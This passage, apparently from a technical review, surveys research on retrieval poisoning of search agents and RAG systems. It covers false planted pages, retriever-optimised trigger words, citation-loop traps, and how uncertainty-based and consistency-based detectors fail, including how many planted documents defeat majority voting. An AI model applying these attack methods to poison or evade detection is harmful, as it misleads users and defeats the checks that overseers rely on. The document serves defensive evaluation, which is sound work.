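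The study compares ordinary search with poisoned search, so it is missing the same baseline as *When Context Bites*. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the before-and-after comparison, although it planted no false documents. It took questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong both with and without search, and compared the model's stated confidence in the wrong answers. On HotpotQA, mean confidence was 86% without search, 91% when a prompt told the model to search, and 97% after training to use search. On Natural Questions, the figures were 88%, 90% and 95%.

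Running code, unlike searching, lowered confidence in wrong answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, that confidence fell from 97% without code to 92% with it, and to 87% after training. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference between the tools to the feedback they give. A faulty program may fail or return an impossible number, whereas a search returns text that looks relevant even when it is wrong. An agent can therefore become more confident just because it has searched.

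A test on building regulations found a larger change in stated confidence, but it was still of little use. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a model gave its top confidence rating to 95% of its answers when its document index was clean and to 75% when the index contained planted text. The model became less confident in general, but not about the particular answers that were wrong. With the planted text, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.489 for telling right answers from wrong ones, slightly worse than guessing. They were a little better at detecting the tampering. A rule that flags every answer below the top rating would flag 25% of the answers from the poisoned index and 5% of those from the clean one, for an AUROC of 0.60.

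### Plain wording and careful wording

An attacker can choose how a false page sounds. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that intercepts an agent's tool results and alters them before the agent reads them. In one set of tests, five agents judged whether claims from a fact-checking dataset were true. Without false passages, 7.9% of their verdicts were wrong. With one false passage in ten, 40.2% were wrong, and with three in ten, 55.8% were. Raising the number to five added only about two percentage points.

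The most effective false passages were written like neutral news reports and led to wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time. The rate was 42.4% for passages in a formal style with citations and statistics, and 36.9% for passages in an informal, hedged style. In one example, a plain summary of New Zealand's abortion law led GPT-4o to call a false claim true and report high confidence.

These styles differ in several ways at once, so Zhan and colleagues also tested hedging alone. They wrote pairs of passages with the same content, one using phrases like "results suggest" and the other "results prove". When the claim was true, agents made errors on 14.5% of hedged passages and 6.8% of confident ones. When it was false, the rates were 43.1% and 45.7%, so hedging did little to help agents spot falsehoods.

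This result rests on small numbers. The percentages for true claims correspond to 10 errors in 69 trials and 5 in 73, and the whole increase came from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. If the effect is real, it is a problem for warnings based on uncertainty, because a careful scientific source may create more doubt than a blunt falsehood. That is an inference, since the test recorded verdicts, not changes in uncertainty.

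False passages misled newer models less often, but still frequently. When half the passages were false, the original five agents gave wrong verdicts 58.4% of the time on average. Five newer models averaged 42.5%, with individual rates from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Zhan and colleagues also tested an attack that an estimate of uncertainty about the answer would probably miss. They added fake academic papers that cited one another in a circle, so an agent doing a literature review could use up its tool calls following the citations. The newer models entered these traps in 72.7% of runs on average, and resistance to false passages did not predict resistance to the traps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3 noted that it could not find the original papers and gave its confidence as medium, but kept following the fake references.

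### Why a direct falsehood lowers uncertainty

Copying is part of the explanation. If a page contains the sentence "Orison Fabrication met both requirements", the model can copy a complete answer, and every word of that answer becomes more probable. The true records contain no such sentence, so to answer Brindle, the model has to combine certificate dates with delivery times. Repeated attempts may go wrong at different points or end in different wording. The false page therefore lowers uncertainty over both wording and meaning.

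Models also seem to discount what they already believe when they receive outside evidence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe this with a formula. In the two-answer case, if the model starts with odds of O to 1 in favour of the truth, and a false message favours the wrong answer by a factor of L, the new odds are

O^w / L

A model that combined the evidence by the rules of probability would have w = 1, as in the earlier example. In arithmetic tests on nine models, Kawada and Kellis measured w between 0.20 and 0.65. The weight was also lower when a tool supplied the answer than when a user stated the same value, which is a problem for search agents because they get their evidence through tools.

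With this weight included, the model's uncertainty rises only if

O^(w−1) < L < O^(w+1)

The table shows the upper limit, above which a false document makes the model more certain. The value of 0.4 is near the middle of the measured range.

| Starting probability of the truth | Upper limit if w = 1 | Upper limit if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.25 | 1.76 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 21.7 |
| 0.99 | 9,801 | 622 |

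At a starting probability of 0.9, a falsehood now needs to be only about a quarter as persuasive as before to avoid triggering the warning. Weak falsehoods become easier to detect, because discounting the model's existing belief moves the odds towards even. With w = 0.4, even a message that favours neither answer (L = 1) lowers the probability of the truth from 0.9 to 0.71, which raises uncertainty. The results of the arithmetic tests may not carry over exactly to web pages, but the same pattern would produce more alarms for harmless text and fewer for convincing lies.

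Falsehoods are particularly effective when they match a mistake the model was already likely to make. Kawada and Kellis give the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. If a calculator returns 137 and the model already gave 137 some probability, the result reinforces the error. In a search, the equivalent would be a page that repeats a popular misconception.

A model may also accept a falsehood when it answers, even though it can recognise the falsehood when asked to check. Kawada and Kellis found that, on logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected in a separate check. Dong and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they tested GPT-4.1-mini on unreliable web pages. Uncertainty about the answer will not reveal a conflict that the model detects only when asked to check.

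### When a falsehood still raises uncertainty

Some false passages do make models less certain. In the CK-PLUG tests described earlier, replacing the correct name with a random one tended to raise entropy at the answer. The quality of the fakes may account for much of the difference. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments in which a single passage contradicted the model's memory. Models kept their own answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name, but followed the false passage 96% of the time when it was fluent and coherent. A swapped name can clash with the rest of its passage, as Montreal does in a text about the Habsburg Empire, but a passage written around the false answer contains no such clue.

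Plausibility matters for the same reason. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on their own knowledge when a passage was less plausible, so a warning is most likely to flag an implausible fake about a well-known subject.

Strong prior knowledge helps a model resist misleading passages, but such passages often mislead models that know the right answer. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions that each had answered correctly without any context. False passages that addressed the question led them to the intended wrong answer 75% of the time, and true passages that did not apply to the question did so 29% of the time. The test counted a single correct answer as knowledge, so some of the original correct answers may have been lucky guesses or only weakly held. Both rates fell when the researchers required correct answers under three different orderings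 of the options.

True passages alongside a false one can also keep a model from becoming too sure. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B three passages per question and varied how many were false. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 42% of the questions it could answer from memory when one passage was false, 46% when two were and 57% when all three were. Yigit-Sert also rated how assertive each wrong answer sounded, from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). Compared with wrong answers given with three genuine passages, GPT-4o's wrong answers scored an average of 1.61 points higher when all three passages were false, but 1.17 points higher when only one was. For Llama, the differences were 1.59 and 0.87.

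The difference between one false passage and three suggests that the true passages introduced some doubt, but even with one false passage, the wrong answers sounded far more definite than those given with genuine passages alone. The genuine passages are a poor baseline, though. GPT-4o also answered 38% of the questions wrongly with them, and those answers must have been mostly hedged, since otherwise the score could not have risen by 1.61 on a two-point scale. Some were probably statements that the passages did not contain the answer, which the test counted as wrong. The sample was also small, with 74 questions for GPT-4o and 49 for Llama, and only one person rated the wording.

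A search agent also has to find the true sources before the software measures the model's uncertainty. GPT-5.4 seldom found a complete chain of true sources in the noisy *DRNOISE* tasks.

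## Set a threshold and test it in other domains

Some false pages make a model less certain, so an operator who wants to catch them has to decide how large a rise in uncertainty should trigger a warning. The usual method needs only harmless documents. The operator measures the uncertainty change for, say, 200 of them and sets the threshold at the value that only the ten largest changes exceed. If that value is 0.42 nats, any later document that raises uncertainty by more than 0.42 nats triggers a warning, and the expected false alarm rate is 5%.

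This method doesn't need examples of poisoned documents, which are hard to collect and may not resemble the next attack. But it controls only the false alarm rate. The share of poisoned documents that raise uncertainty by more than 0.42 could be 60% or zero. The false alarm rate is also approximate. With 200 documents, the true rate could by chance be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, and a threshold for a 1% rate would depend on only two documents.

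A bigger problem is that the 0.42 value comes from one model reading one kind of document to answer one kind of question. Changing any of these can shift the scores of harmless documents, poisoned documents or both.

### The same method on different subjects

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested ten filters for poisoned documents on general, medical, financial and legal collections. Most of the filters examine the retrieved text rather than the model's uncertainty about its answer, but operators have to set their thresholds in the same way. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of poisoned documents the filter missed, then the percentage of harmless documents it flagged.

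| Filter | General | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the document | 100 / 0.5 | 6.2 / 0 | 100 / 0.5 | 55.1 / 0 |
| DRS | 85.4 / 15.4 | 70.0 / 3.5 | 83.3 / 9.4 | 81.6 / 12.8 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0 / 14.9 | 0 / 1.4 | 0.9 / 66.5 | 0.4 / 14.7 |

TrustRAG looks for groups of suspiciously similar documents, using the same cut-offs for every collection. Those cut-offs removed 1.4% of the harmless medical documents but two thirds of the harmless financial ones. DRS flags documents that differ from clean ones in unusual directions. Its threshold was set separately for each collection to give a 1% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 3 to 15 times that. The perplexity filter kept false alarms below 1% but missed every poisoned document in two of the four collections. Part of the variation between collections comes from differences in the attacks. The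 poisoned text in the general collection was written by the attack's creators, while Kumar and Sahaym generated the rest from a template.

A detector's threshold can also stop working even when the detector still ranks documents well. On one altered set of poisoned medical documents, Kumar and Sahaym's own detector had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents at its existing threshold. With a new threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it missed 32.1%.

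Resetting the threshold can be enough if the signal still works in a new domain. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) used a model's internal activations to score whether a passage could answer a question. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions on every dataset, but the best threshold differed between datasets. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset, without changing the score, improved results by 2.7% to 23.7%.

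Sometimes the signal itself does not work in a new domain. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) tested systems that use a model's uncertainty to decide when to search. On biomedical questions, a system based on token probabilities reacted too readily to technical vocabulary, while two systems based on entropy did no better than a model that never searched. The paper suggests that the entropy estimates in these two systems do not work across subjects.

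Answer length can also move a score across a threshold. Suppose one token in an answer has a negative log-probability of 3 and every other token has 0.1. The mean is 0.68 for a five-token answer and 0.20 for a thirty-token answer, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the short one.

### One retrieved passage or several

*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) removed the effect of length before testing perplexity as a detector. The researchers used four open models, the largest being Qwen2.5-14B, on HotpotQA and on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. For each question, they collected an answer based on the retrieved passages and a version of it with one unsupported change, such as a different name, date or number. A language model checked that the passages did not support the change. They then matched the two kinds of answers by word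 count, so that length alone distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.53.

Perplexity separated the altered answers from the faithful ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The best of three methods that compare the answer's text with the passages scored 0.68 to 0.84. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in six of the eight.

This was a favourable test for perplexity. The model added details to the altered answers only because it was prompted to, so it is likely to give those details a low probability when it scores the answers against the passages. But an agent's own mistakes are usually things the model was already likely to write.

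Ansari and Agrahari tested natural mistakes by giving the models fewer passages and labelling the unsupported answers that resulted. The table shows the AUROC of perplexity for three combinations, with 100 answers in each row.

| Model and dataset | Passages | Unsupported answers | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 71 | 0.285 (0.180–0.400) |
| | 2 | 30 | 0.754 (0.644–0.852) |
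| | 4 | 26 | 0.825 (0.724–0.914) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 1 | 93 | 0.200 (0.069–0.398) |
| | 2 | 43 | 0.757 (0.658–0.847) |
| | 4 | 48 | 0.827 (0.741–0.905) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 2 | 42 | 0.634 (0.521–0.746) |
| | 4 | 33 | 0.620 (0.501–0.735) |

With one passage, the ranking reversed for Gemma and Qwen, so unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones. In some cases the passage lacked the decisive fact and the model supplied a plausible answer from memory. In others the model declined to answer but repeated names from the question that the passage did not mention. Both kinds of text are easy for a model to predict and therefore have low perplexity.

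The normal ranking returned with a second passage, but the added passage may not be the whole reason, because the one-passage answers came from a separate sample and far more of them were unsupported. The Qwen figure for one passage is also based on only seven supported answers, although its whole interval is below 0.5. For Llama, perplexity was a weak detector at every depth shown.

A search agent can easily have only one passage after its first search. If its operator set the perplexity threshold using runs with several useful pages, the detector could flag supported answers and pass unsupported ones.

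Performance also fell on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked unsupported claims. Across 875 answers written by other models, perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.584. Gemma's AUROC was 0.515, down from 0.908 on the altered HotpotQA answers. A score that combines perplexity with two more probability measures and the distance in meaning between the answer and the passages had a mean AUROC of 0.643.

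All these figures concern answers that the retrieved text does not support. If an agent adopts the Orison review's claim, the retrieved text supports its answer, so even a perfect detector of this kind would not flag it. The AUROC of 0.91 is therefore not evidence that perplexity can catch poisoned documents.

### Normal changes in five domains

To judge whether a rise in uncertainty is unusual, an operator has to know how ordinary documents affect the model's uncertainty in that domain. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *URAG* on eight datasets covering healthcare, code, scientific research, mathematics and general text. They turned every task into multiple-choice questions and used conformal prediction, which expresses uncertainty as the set of answers the model cannot rule out.

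The method starts with practice questions whose answers are known. In its simpler version, the software records the probability the model gave to each correct option and finds the level that at least 90% of those probabilities reach. If that level is 0.2, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.2. For example, if the model gives Brindle 0.6, Orison 0.3 and a third firm 0.1, the set contains two options, Brindle and Orison. A larger set means more uncertainty. URAG averages the size of this set with the size of the set from a second version, which uses the cumulative probability of the ranked options.

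The set should contain the right answer about 90% of the time, but only if new questions resemble the practice questions. A poisoned document can break this condition and shrink the set to a single wrong answer.

With Llama 3.1 8B and ordinary retrieval, the effect of good documents varied widely between datasets. On LCA, where the model matches a code change to its description, documents cut the average set size from 4.64 to 2.46. On HealthVer, a set of health claims, they improved accuracy from 45% to 54% but raised the average set size slightly, from 2.62 to 2.65. The same happened on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. A small rise in set size would therefore be very unusual on LCA but normal on HealthVer.

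Nguyen and colleagues then added ten random irrelevant documents to the ten the system had retrieved. They ran this test on three datasets: ODEX, in which the model completes Python functions; LCA; and DialFact, which contains claims from conversations. Each cell gives accuracy, then average set size, for ordinary retrieval-augmented generation.

| Dataset | No documents | Ten retrieved | Ten retrieved and ten irrelevant |
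|---|---|---|---|
| ODEX | 88%; 1.66 | 86%; 1.69 | 85%; 1.64 |
| LCA | 21%; 4.64 | 76%; 2.46 | 22%; 4.47 |
| DialFact | 47%; 2.55 | 72%; 2.05 | 47%; 2.36 |

Results on ODEX hardly changed, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the model's ability to do the task without help. On LCA and DialFact, the irrelevant documents cancelled almost all the benefit of retrieval. Document length may also have contributed. LCA documents average about 24,000 words, compared with 770 for DialFact and 240 for ODEX, so irrelevant text could more easily crowd out the useful parts.

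Uncertainty rose sharply on LCA and moderately on DialFact compared with clean retrieval, but a live agent has no clean copy of its search results to use as a baseline. Uncertainty fell slightly on all three datasets compared with using no documents, so testing the model with and without the entire batch would have given no warning. Adding the documents one at a time could have revealed the rise, provided the useful documents came first.

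The model's prior knowledge also makes a threshold harder to set. On HealthVer questions that Llama had answered correctly without documents, ordinary retrieval gave 88% accuracy and an average set size of 2.59. On questions it had answered incorrectly without documents, accuracy was 27%, but the average set size was only slightly larger, at 2.69. Each question has three options, so both averages are close to the maximum, and no threshold on set size could separate the two groups well.

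Set size also changed with the model. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter Llama with a 3-billion-parameter version, accuracy on LCA fell from 76% to 63% and the set size rose from 2.46 to 3.26. On HealthVer, accuracy fell from 54% to 41%, but the set size fell slightly, from 2.65 to 2.61. An operator who switches models therefore needs new clean data to set the threshold, just as Sun and colleagues needed a separate reliability curve for each model.

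### Early and late in a search

Uncertainty also drifts during a run. Lin, Lan and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed, and compared the replies with a prediction based only on the step number. They tested this on 300 HotpotQA questions, with a limit of six steps, and in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks in up to 50 steps.

| Agent and task | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Calibration error, stated confidence (points) | Calibration error, step number (points) |
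|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | 20.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | 65.0 | 0.9 |

Here AUROC measures how well a score separates runs that succeeded from runs that failed. On HotpotQA, stated confidence did slightly better than the step number, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld it did clearly worse, because successful runs tend to finish early and failing ones continue towards the step limit. Llama's stated confidence tended to be higher in failed runs than in successful ones. For a fourth agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated confidence ranked HotpotQA runs better than the step number did, although it was much less well calibrated.

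Averaging over all steps can hide large calibration errors. Suppose an agent always states 50% confidence but succeeds in 70% of early-step cases and 30% of late-step cases. If there are equal numbers of each, the average success rate is 50% and the overall calibration error is zero, even though the agent is 20 points underconfident early and 20 points overconfident late.

Lin, Lan and colleagues found this pattern on HotpotQA, where Qwen2.5-32B was 17 points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth. A single correction curve fitted to all the steps cut the overall calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B went from 12 points underconfident in its first ten steps to 42 points overconfident in its last ten. Llama and Gemini were overconfident from the start and became more so, although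 Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 steps.

None of these experiments planted false documents, and household tasks are very different from web research. But the results are still a good reason not to use one confidence threshold for a whole run. A threshold that works in the first two steps may miss most failures in the last two. A with-and-without comparison is less affected by this problem, because drift that affects both sets of answers equally cancels out. The comparison doesn't help if confidence late in the run is close to 100% in both sets, since there is then almost no change to measure.

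### When poisoned documents are rare

Even a threshold that works as intended can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 documents are poisoned, and a detector flags 60% of the poisoned documents and 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 60 poisoned documents and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about 1.2% of its 5,055 warnings would be right.

In general, if π is the share of poisoned documents, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the false alarm rate, the share of warnings that are right is

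precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

In this example, a warning raises the probability that a document is poisoned about twelvefold, because s/f is 12, but the probability is still small because it was very small before the warning. For half of the warnings to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.06% while the detector still caught 60% of poisoned documents.

The share of warnings that are correct depends heavily on what the operator wants to catch. If the targets were content farms and similar sites, which made up 4.3% of Dong and colleagues' search results, 35% of the warnings would be correct at the same detection and false alarm rates.

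False alarms also build up over a run. With a 5% false alarm rate per retrieval, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent retrievals is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

If each retrieval has a 5% chance of a false alarm and these chances are independent, about 40% of clean runs with ten retrievals would trigger a warning. If an agent makes seven searches and tests five documents from each, there are 35 chances for a false alarm, and the figure rises to 83%. To keep the share of clean runs that trigger a warning at 5% over ten retrievals, the false alarm rate per retrieval would have to be about 0.5%. In practice, false alarms within a run are probably not independent, because the question and the history stay the same. Fewer clean runs would then trigger a warning, but those that did would tend to trigger several.

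Detectors for hidden commands show the same fall in precision as attacks become rarer. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one detector's warnings were right 89.3% of the time when 1 in 10 inputs contained an attack, 43.1% when 1 in 100 did, and 7.0% when 1 in 1,000 did. A smaller model's warnings were right 81.3%, 28.4% and 3.8% of the time at those same rates.

The type of harmless case can change a detector's precision as much as the share of attacks can. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of runs contained an attack, 11.7% of its warnings were right if the harmless runs were all ordinary, but only 3.9% were right if they were all difficult cases. For a detector based on rising uncertainty, difficult cases would include true corrections and irrelevant pages from the same field as the question.

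Ansari and Agrahari's results need the same adjustment. In each of their eight controlled combinations, some threshold made at least 95% of warnings correct, and at those thresholds perplexity typically caught 37% of unsupported answers. If faithful and unsupported answers were equally common in those tests, about 1.9% of faithful answers were wrongly flagged. If only 1 in 100 answers were unsupported, about 16% of warnings at the same thresholds would be correct.

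### A test plan

The operator should test the detector on subjects that were not used to build it. For example, they could develop it on encyclopaedia questions and company records, then test it on medicine, law and product recommendations. Before seeing any test results, the operator should decide how to estimate uncertainty, where to set the threshold, and whether a rise or a fall in the score counts as a warning.

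Fixing the score's direction before testing prevents a detector from looking more reliable than it is. Qwen's perplexity on SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.200 with one passage and 0.757 with two. If a tester reversed the score for the one-passage case after seeing the result, its AUROC would become 0.800, and perplexity would look reliable in both cases. But a live detector has to use the same direction for both, and either direction would fail badly in one of them.

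The test should use matched runs, which differ only in the document under study. For each question, the tester freezes the agent's history and measures the uncertainty change for several additions:

| Added document | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A false document that states a wrong answer | Whether the detector catches the attack |
| A true document of similar length and style that states the right answer | Whether the detector reacts to falsehood or just to a direct answer |
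| A true document that corrects a mistake the model has made | Whether useful corrections cause false alarms |
| An irrelevant document on the same subject | Whether ordinary retrieval errors cause false alarms |

The agent should also complete full runs with and without the false document, since a page can affect later searches. Dahal and Xiong (2026) give a good model for this in *Prevented is Not Protected*. They record four answers to each question, one for each combination of clean or poisoned passages, with or without the defence. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage each, the TrustRAG defence removed the attacker's answer from 20 outputs but introduced it into 20 others, so comparing only the totals with and without the defence would have shown no effect.

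Those counts came from searching the outputs for the attacker's answer, which can mistake a rejection for an endorsement. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 outputs, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 supposed introductions, the defended system mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. A test plan therefore needs people to check a sample of the labels.

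Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that use retrieval scores, with thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate on clean passages. With one poisoned passage, one of these detectors caught 59 of 60 outputs containing the attacker's answer on HotpotQA, but only 32 of 64 on Natural Questions. With five poisoned passages, it caught almost none on either dataset. Testers should therefore report results separately for each domain and each number of poisoned documents.

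Pooling domains can even make a useless detector look good. Suppose a detector gives every medical document a score of 0.8 and every legal document a score of 0.2. Its AUROC within each domain is 0.5, no better than chance. But if the test has 90 bad and 10 good medical documents, and 10 bad and 90 good legal ones, the pooled AUROC is 0.90. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) explains that a pooled AUROC includes comparisons between bad cases in one group and good cases in another, so a different mix of groups can change which detector appears better.

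The plan should also include simple baselines, such as document length, answer length and step number. Kumar and Sahaym examined the data used to test D-SCAN, the attention-based detector described earlier. The clean documents all had 100 words, while the poisoned ones had between 119 and 162. Word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999, higher than D-SCAN's own results, so length may explain some of D-SCAN's success. In the HotpotQA runs, 77% of those that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit of six. But the total number of steps isn't available during a run, so the step-number baseline should use only the steps taken so far.

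*PARALLAX* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, adds three checks for any AUROC above 0.85. The lower end of its confidence interval should be at least 0.80, the score should fall to chance when testers shuffle the labels, and the detector should beat a simple comparison of the text by at least 0.05. For agents, testers should compute the confidence interval by resampling whole runs, because steps within a run share an outcome.

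For each domain, the tester should then report the AUROC and, at the fixed threshold, the share of bad documents missed, the false alarm rate and the share of clean runs with at least one warning. Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning gave no false alarm rate at the threshold in use. Measuring a very low false alarm rate takes a lot of harmless data. For example, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.06%, a tester needs about 5,000 independent harmless documents with no false alarms.

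If the detector fails in a new domain, the operator can use the AUROC to judge whether new calibration data could help. If the AUROC is high, the operator can set a new threshold using harmless documents from that domain and test it on fresh examples. If it is close to 0.5, no threshold will separate good documents from bad ones. If it is well below 0.5, the detector tends to rank good documents as more suspicious than bad ones, and the operator should not use it in that domain without a way to recognise in advance when this reversal will happen.

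## Add checks that do not rely on the model's confidence

When a false page makes the model more certain, any warning has to come from something other than the model's uncertainty, such as the other search results, the page's wording or its retrieval scores.

### Look for a consistent majority

The simplest alternative is to compare the search results with one another. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, do this in four steps:

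1. The model answers the question from each document alone. The software drops any document that does not give it an answer.
2. A smaller model tests each pair of answers for contradiction.
3. The software finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The model writes its final answer from that set alone.

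In an example from Shen and colleagues, someone asks for the best-selling smartphone in the United States in 2023. Three documents lead to the answer "iPhone" or "iPhone 14", and two planted documents lead to "fakePhone". The three iPhone documents form the largest consistent set, so the software discards the planted documents.

The method needs only the text and ranking of the documents, so it works with closed models. The researchers tested it with GPT-4o-mini on 100 news questions, each with ten documents. One poisoned document at the top of the results lowered accuracy from 77% to 45% without the defence, and from 76% to 70% with it. The extra steps raised the median response time for a small model from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

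Shen and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose that k documents include k′ planted ones, that the genuine documents all agree, and that the contradiction test never makes a mistake. Every planted document contradicts every genuine one, so no consistent set can contain both kinds. The genuine documents form a set of k − k′, and a set of planted documents has at most k′ members. The genuine set is therefore larger whenever

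k′ < k/2

When the contradiction test makes errors, the proof still applies if up to a fifth of the documents are planted, provided there are enough documents and the errors are rare enough. In simulations, the method still worked with about 3 planted documents out of 10, or 7 out of 20.

By the same argument, the filter does more harm than good when most of the documents are poisoned. If three of the five phone documents name fakePhone, they form the largest set, and the software discards both genuine documents. The model then reads only false pages, with no conflicting document to make it less confident.

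An attacker needs a majority only among the search results that lead to an answer. In the Google results used for these tests, an average of 19% to 31% of documents contained the correct answer word for word, depending on the dataset. That is two or three documents in ten, so three planted pages might be enough.

The supplier question would be even harder. A shipment record on its own does not identify Brindle, so the model could not answer from it, and the software would drop it in step 1. The Orison review gives an answer, so it could be the only document left. The method suits questions that several pages answer directly, but not those that require an agent to combine records.

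For long lists of results, a second version draws small random groups of documents and compares the answers from each group. It gives each document 90% of the weight of the one ranked above it, which protects against planted pages far down the list but not at the top. With 50 documents, a planted page reached the final selection for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked last. Shen and colleagues argue that reaching the top is difficult because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation. This argument is weaker for obscure topics, where a planted page has few competitors.

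The contradiction test may also matter less than it seems. In one experiment, the researchers reversed each of its results with 50% probability, which made the test no better than a coin flip. The table shows Mistral 7B's accuracy on the news questions when one of ten documents contained a hidden command.

| Position of the planted document | No defence (%) | Defence with random contradiction results (%) | Normal defence (%) |
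|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49 | 55 | 68 |
| Last | 12 | 51 | 60 |

When the planted document ranked last, most of the improvement remained even when the contradiction test's results were random. Much of the improvement probably came from dropping documents and preferring higher-ranked ones. The test contributed more when the planted document ranked first.

### Test the text for signs of manipulation

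A planted page can mislead the model only if the retriever selects it. Some attackers add words that raise the retriever's score for the page on a particular question, even if those words make little sense to a person. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for these words.

The GMTP method first uses gradients to find up to ten tokens that contribute most to the match between the document and the question. The gradients measure how much the retriever's score would change if each token changed slightly. GMTP then hides these tokens one at a time and has a small language model, BERT, predict the missing token from the rest of the text. The document's score is the average probability of the five least predictable tokens, and GMTP removes documents whose score is too low.

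The threshold is a tenth of the average score for 1,000 documents known to be relevant. On Natural Questions, relevant documents averaged about 30%, which puts the threshold at around 3%. Planted documents averaged 0.03% or less. With the study's main retriever, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the planted documents in tests of three attacks on three datasets. One attack used a language model to make the added words sound natural. GMTP caught all of those documents, while a perplexity filter caught 21% to 62% of them.

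The filter also removes some useful documents. When there was no attack, it lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 23% to 33% on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. GMTP needs access to the retriever's internal calculations, so a company can run it on its own document index, but an agent that uses a commercial search engine usually cannot.

The more serious limitation is that a false page may contain no strange words. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may miss naturally written misinformation, and they did not test it on any. They point out that an attacker who does not optimise a page cannot be sure that the retriever will select it. However, GPT-5.4's searches returned the plainly written false summary in all 100 noisy *DRNOISE* tasks.

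Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combine several simpler tests in what they call an evaluation agent. It checks documents for suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and text that differs from the other results. From these it estimates the probability of poisoning, P. It also measures how well the documents support the model's answer, F, and how consistent they are with one another, C. The overall trust score is

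T = 0.40F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

A score below 0.5 triggers a warning. When P is above 0.70, the software reduces T by up to 40%, because the other two terms could otherwise hide strong evidence of poisoning.

The researchers altered documents in four ways and tested whether the agent detected the changes. They used general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA and a collection of 40 rules for writing secure software.

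| Change to the document | Caught, general knowledge (%) | Caught, secure coding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added a command or "correction" | 100 | 100 |
| Added a contradicting statement | 53 | 0 |
| Added misleading qualifications | 20 | 0 |
| Replaced a name or number | 0 | 58 |

Each figure comes from only 12 to 15 poisoned cases, so the percentages are uncertain. The agent may have missed some cases because the retriever never returned the altered document. Even so, the agent is much better at catching obvious commands than changed facts. In the coding test, it caught 58% of the cases with replaced names and numbers, but only 29% of its warnings for this type of change were right.

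Part of the problem is that F measures whether the documents support the answer, not whether the documents are true. Suppose a model repeats a false claim from a well-written page, so that F is 0.9 and C is 0.8. For documents with a replaced name or number, P averaged about 0.32. The trust score would be

0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.81

This is well above the warning threshold. The trust score can therefore be high when a model accepts a false page, just as uncertainty can fall.

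The agent did much worse on FEVER, a set of factual claims. It classified 73% of cases correctly, but labelling every case clean would have scored 85%. The average trust scores for clean and poisoned cases differed by only 0.035, compared with 0.225 on TruthfulQA, so moving the threshold would probably not have helped much.

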